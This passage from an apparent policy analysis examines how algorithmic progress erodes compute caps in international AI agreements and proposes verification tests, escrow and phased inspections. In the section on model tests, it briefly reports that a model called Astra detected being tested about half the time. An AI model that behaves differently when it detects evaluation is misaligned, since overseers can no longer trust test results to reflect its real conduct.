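The highest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the minimum fell. The median estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 16 each year. A weighted average gives a factor of 60, which means the compute needed halves every two months, but the author chose the weights subjectively.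 This method measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone else has reached it. That is the relevant measure for a ban on reaching a particular capability, since a violator would mostly be copying.

A pair of models suggests that the higher rates are possible. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 with 9.7 × 10²⁴. The later model used about a seventh of the compute eight and a half months later, which is equivalent to a 15-fold reduction per year. But one pair isn't enough to establish the rate, especially since Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure "speculative" and GPT-5 may not have been the most compute-efficient model at its level.

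There is also reason to expect slower progress on small clusters, because some algorithmic improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example in which a new algorithm might double efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiply it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. It also discusses a 2025 paper that argues that most of the apparent progress in the first stage of training came from a few algorithms of this kind. If that is right, a yearly rate of progress taken from frontier models overstates what someone with a few hundred hidden chips would gain.

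### When the cluster becomes too small to find

A month-long run on 100,000 H100s, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, is easy to find today. A search for hidden sites works fairly well down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody disguises them, poorly at 1,000 and hardly at all at 100. The next table shows how long it would take for the same result to need only that many chips:

| Yearly improvement | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
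|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At the middle rate, the cluster shrinks to the smallest size a search can find before the first 18-month phase ends, and it needs fewer than 500 chips by the end of the second. A developer willing to wait a year instead of a month would need about 8,000 H100s today, already below that limit. With faster chips, the cluster would reach these sizes sooner.

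The rates come from years when companies were buying more and more chips and using many of them for research, so a strict regime might lower the rates, though a light first phase wouldn't.

### Lowering the threshold

The obvious response to improving algorithms is to lower the cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They warn that a model trained at their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins may be much more capable than one trained with the same compute today.

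The parties could build the expected improvement into the cap from the start. To last through an 18-month phase, the cap would have to be 1/5 of the dangerous level at the slowest rate of improvement, 1/15 at the middle rate and 1/64 at the fastest. Alternatively, they could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, which would avoid a new vote for each reduction.

If the cap on training compute falls, the other thresholds have to fall too, including the size above which clusters must be registered. If the 10²⁴ FLOP cap fell sixfold a year, it would be 6.8 × 10²² FLOP after 18 months. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, which needs five years to reach the original cap, would reach the new one in four months. To keep the five-year margin, the parties would have to register every cluster with more than one H100.

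Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could still monitor each declared chip under a lower threshold, but that this would cost more because more people could break the rule. They also expect the same computation to fit eventually on consumer graphics cards, which most proposed registries leave out. Even secret chip factories would become feasible at some point, although such a factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

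A schedule can also be wrong. If the parties assumed a sixfold annual improvement and the true rate was threefold, then after three years their cap would be eight times stricter than necessary. If the true rate was 16-fold, the cap would be 19 times too loose.

Some people would rather let the ceiling rise slowly. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers-advice organisation, compares this to a speed limit and gives the main objection, that limiting a car's fuel stops limiting its speed once engineers build a more efficient engine. Growth rates support the objection. Frontier training compute has roughly quadrupled each year, so with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, developers get 24 times as much effective compute each year. If the ceiling only doubled each year, effective compute would still grow 12-fold. Measured in doublings, that removes only about a fifth of the growth.

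### Restricting research and chips

A research ban would target the advances themselves. Scher and colleagues would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second category could include better methods for training across many small sites. They would use interviews, whistleblowers and the law to check compliance.

That is much weaker evidence than a chip count. Harack and colleagues observe that it is extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a fact, but comparatively easy to account for all the most advanced AI hardware. As in the search for hidden sites, whistleblower programmes would be weakest against secret government projects. A ban on new algorithms would therefore restrain universities and honest companies more than the people the other side worries about most. It could still slow a secret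 project by reducing the published work the project relies on, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of this effect to future research. The ban also would not cover improvements in data unless its terms included them.

Limiting chip production is easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete halt in production as the last resort if tracking fails, and think the concentrated supply chain makes it feasible. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a theory that slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Under this theory, if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks that models can complete would also grow half as fast. The theory passed a test on the Llama and Qwen model families, but the test only related training compute to capability. It didn't examine how having fewer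 chips for experiments affects algorithmic progress.

A production limit would be very expensive. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. A limit would also leave tens of millions of existing H100-equivalents running. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a limit would preserve their lead, and China would be unlikely to accept that without something in return.

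### Settling for warning

Governments could also drop the cap and ask only for advance notice of large training runs. Daley's reference case in War on the Rocks is an agreement of this kind, in which the United States and China declare these runs and let each other monitor them. He calls such an agreement weaker than a cap but still useful, since it lets development continue while reducing the chance of a surprise.

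Better algorithms weaken a ban more than they weaken a system meant to give warning. Frontier developers who find a more efficient method usually keep their chips busy and train a better model rather than run a smaller job, so the largest runs stay large enough to detect. But inspectors can no longer detect a follower who repeats last year's result on a small cluster. That defeats a ban on a particular capability, but it matters much less to a government that mainly wants to know whether its rival is about to pull ahead.

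A leader may lose more than Daley allows for if the follower is a terrorist group or a careless company. Daley acknowledges that warning would not persuade a leader that expects its advantage to be permanent. Notice of a training run might also speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and governments could react similarly to a declared run.

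Warning looks like the most realistic choice for a first agreement, because it requires the least of the parties and doesn't depend on a threshold that is out of date within a year. A cap needs a wide safety margin from the start. It probably also needs some limit on research or chip production if the parties intend to keep it for more than one or two phases, since lowering the cap alone soon leads to registering single chips.

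### Tests for advancing, holding or going back

A phased regime also needs criteria for deciding when a phase is complete. None of the published plans gives a full set of measurable tests. The following table combines the methods and arithmetic described so far. Its figures are illustrative and assume a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and a largest declared site with 100,000 H100s.

| Test | Advance | Hold | Go back |
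|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute with a confirmed owner and site | At least 99%, with no sign of a missing cluster above 8,000 H100s | 95 to 99% | Below 95%, or a large batch goes missing |
| Trial inspections with 30 planted discrepancies | Inspectors find all 30 | They find 24 to 29 | They find fewer than 24 |
| Time from breach to detection | Under two weeks | Two to four weeks | Longer than four weeks |
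| Reliability of the current tools | No successful attack in six months of testing | Flaws with a known repair | A flaw that lets a prover forge results |

The limit of 8,000 H100s is roughly the number a hidden site would need to reach the cap in a year. The largest declared site would reach it in four weeks, so a verifier that needs longer would learn of a breach only after the model is finished. In the trial inspections, a neutral team would plant 30 discrepancies (false serial numbers, mislabelled jobs or missing servers) at a cooperating site. Inspectors who normally miss a tenth of such discrepancies would have only about a 4 per cent chance of finding all 30.

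The 99 per cent is the weakest of these figures. One per cent of the world's stock would still be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, far more than the cap can allow in one place. The 99 per cent figure is therefore acceptable only if other evidence shows that many unrelated owners hold the missing chips. It would still be much better than today, when about 78 per cent of the stock can be traced to an owner from public data.

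Returning to an earlier phase shouldn't mean fewer checks. If a thief stole the keys that sign on-chip reports, the parties would stop relying on those reports and return to inspectors, network taps or, if necessary, switched-off chips. The parties should penalize a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, not respond by returning to an earlier phase, because a government could otherwise escape the stricter checks by breaking the rules.

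The parties would also need to limit how long they can delay the next phase because its tools aren't ready. Suppose they set the cap at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous. At a sixfold yearly improvement, that margin is gone after 15 months, whether or not the tools are ready. Once the time limit passes, the parties would lower the cap or pause the largest runs until the tools pass their tests.

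Tests of the models themselves have become a less reliable way to measure the margin. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours adds that capability checkpoints come late, when someone could already steal the model. A test result that shows a dangerous ability should therefore be enough to tighten the rules, but relaxing them should require more than a reassuring result.

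### Is a slow start worth the risk?

A government that expects strict controls in two years can use that time to buy chips and leave them out of the registry, or to train its largest models before the cap applies. The world is adding about 17 million H100-equivalents this year. At that pace, if one in every thousand chips added over 18 months went missing, the total would be about 26,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. If the search for hidden chips ends once every new chip is tracked, chips that a government hid before the controls started may never be found.

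A first phase that raises no alarms can also reassure people more than it should. Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and the first phase has a one-in-five chance of catching a cheater within a year. After a year without an alarm, their estimate should fall only to about 26 per cent. If the checks would catch nine cheaters in ten, it should fall to about 4 per cent. A politician who hears "a year of full compliance" won't easily be able to tell how strong the checks were.

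The regime may then never leave its first phase, just as the 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, which required inspectors to verify. Companies can also help keep the regime in that phase. Harack and colleagues expect them to lobby, move their supply chains and adjust their products to fall outside the rules. The example they give is the chips that Nvidia designed for China after the United States limited its exports there. Scher and colleagues say that waiting also raises the chance of developments that could make reliable monitoring impossible, such as AI that speeds up its own development, or chip production spreading to more suppliers.

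The case for starting small is that governments may refuse to start any other way. Harack and colleagues find that the implementation phase has often decided whether arms control deals and agreements to end civil wars succeeded, because each side fears a sudden shift of power against it. They describe several ways to soften that shift:

- *Escrow.* A government lists its sites and chips, computes a hash of each entry and gives its rival only the hashes. It reveals individual entries later, perhaps after a delay that shrinks over the years. It can't change the list in the meantime.
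- *Exemptions.* Each side may keep a few sites or jobs out of view at first, and the number falls over time.
- *Delegation.* Neutral inspectors do the early visits, and the rival's own inspectors take over once both sides are used to them.

Escrow and site exemptions both carry risks. A government could put false entries in escrow, and they may go undetected for years if nobody asks to see a random sample. An exempt site is the most obvious place for a forbidden training run, so the size limit for exempt sites has to be set according to the cap on training compute. A site with 5,000 H100s would take 19 months to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but only six days to reach one of 10²⁴.

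Escrow is particularly useful against stockpiling. If both governments hand over their hashes on the day talks begin, any large site that inspectors find later either matches an entry or counts as evidence of a false declaration. Neither side has to reveal any addresses to the other while they negotiate.

Harack and colleagues also recommend steps that need no treaty. States can start tracking AI chips now and keep the records to themselves, and they can build AI data centres away from weapons plants and other secret sites. Inspectors can walk past racks of chips without learning much, but no government will let them into a site where they might see a new missile. Moving a data centre later would be slow and expensive, so where a state builds one this year may determine whether anyone can inspect it in 2030.

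Nuclear verification improved with practice, and AI inspectors would have just as much to learn. By counting chips at friendly sites for a year, they would find out how often honest records contain mistakes. They have to know this before they can accuse anyone of cheating.

These benefits last much longer than the first phase's cap. Better algorithms can make a FLOP cap obsolete in a year, but a chip registry, trained inspectors and well-placed buildings remain useful. It therefore makes sense to begin the accounting immediately, even with checks too weak to enforce a ban, provided nobody treats the early results as proof of compliance. The agreement should also set the date of the next phase in advance, and pause the largest runs if the tools aren't ready by then.
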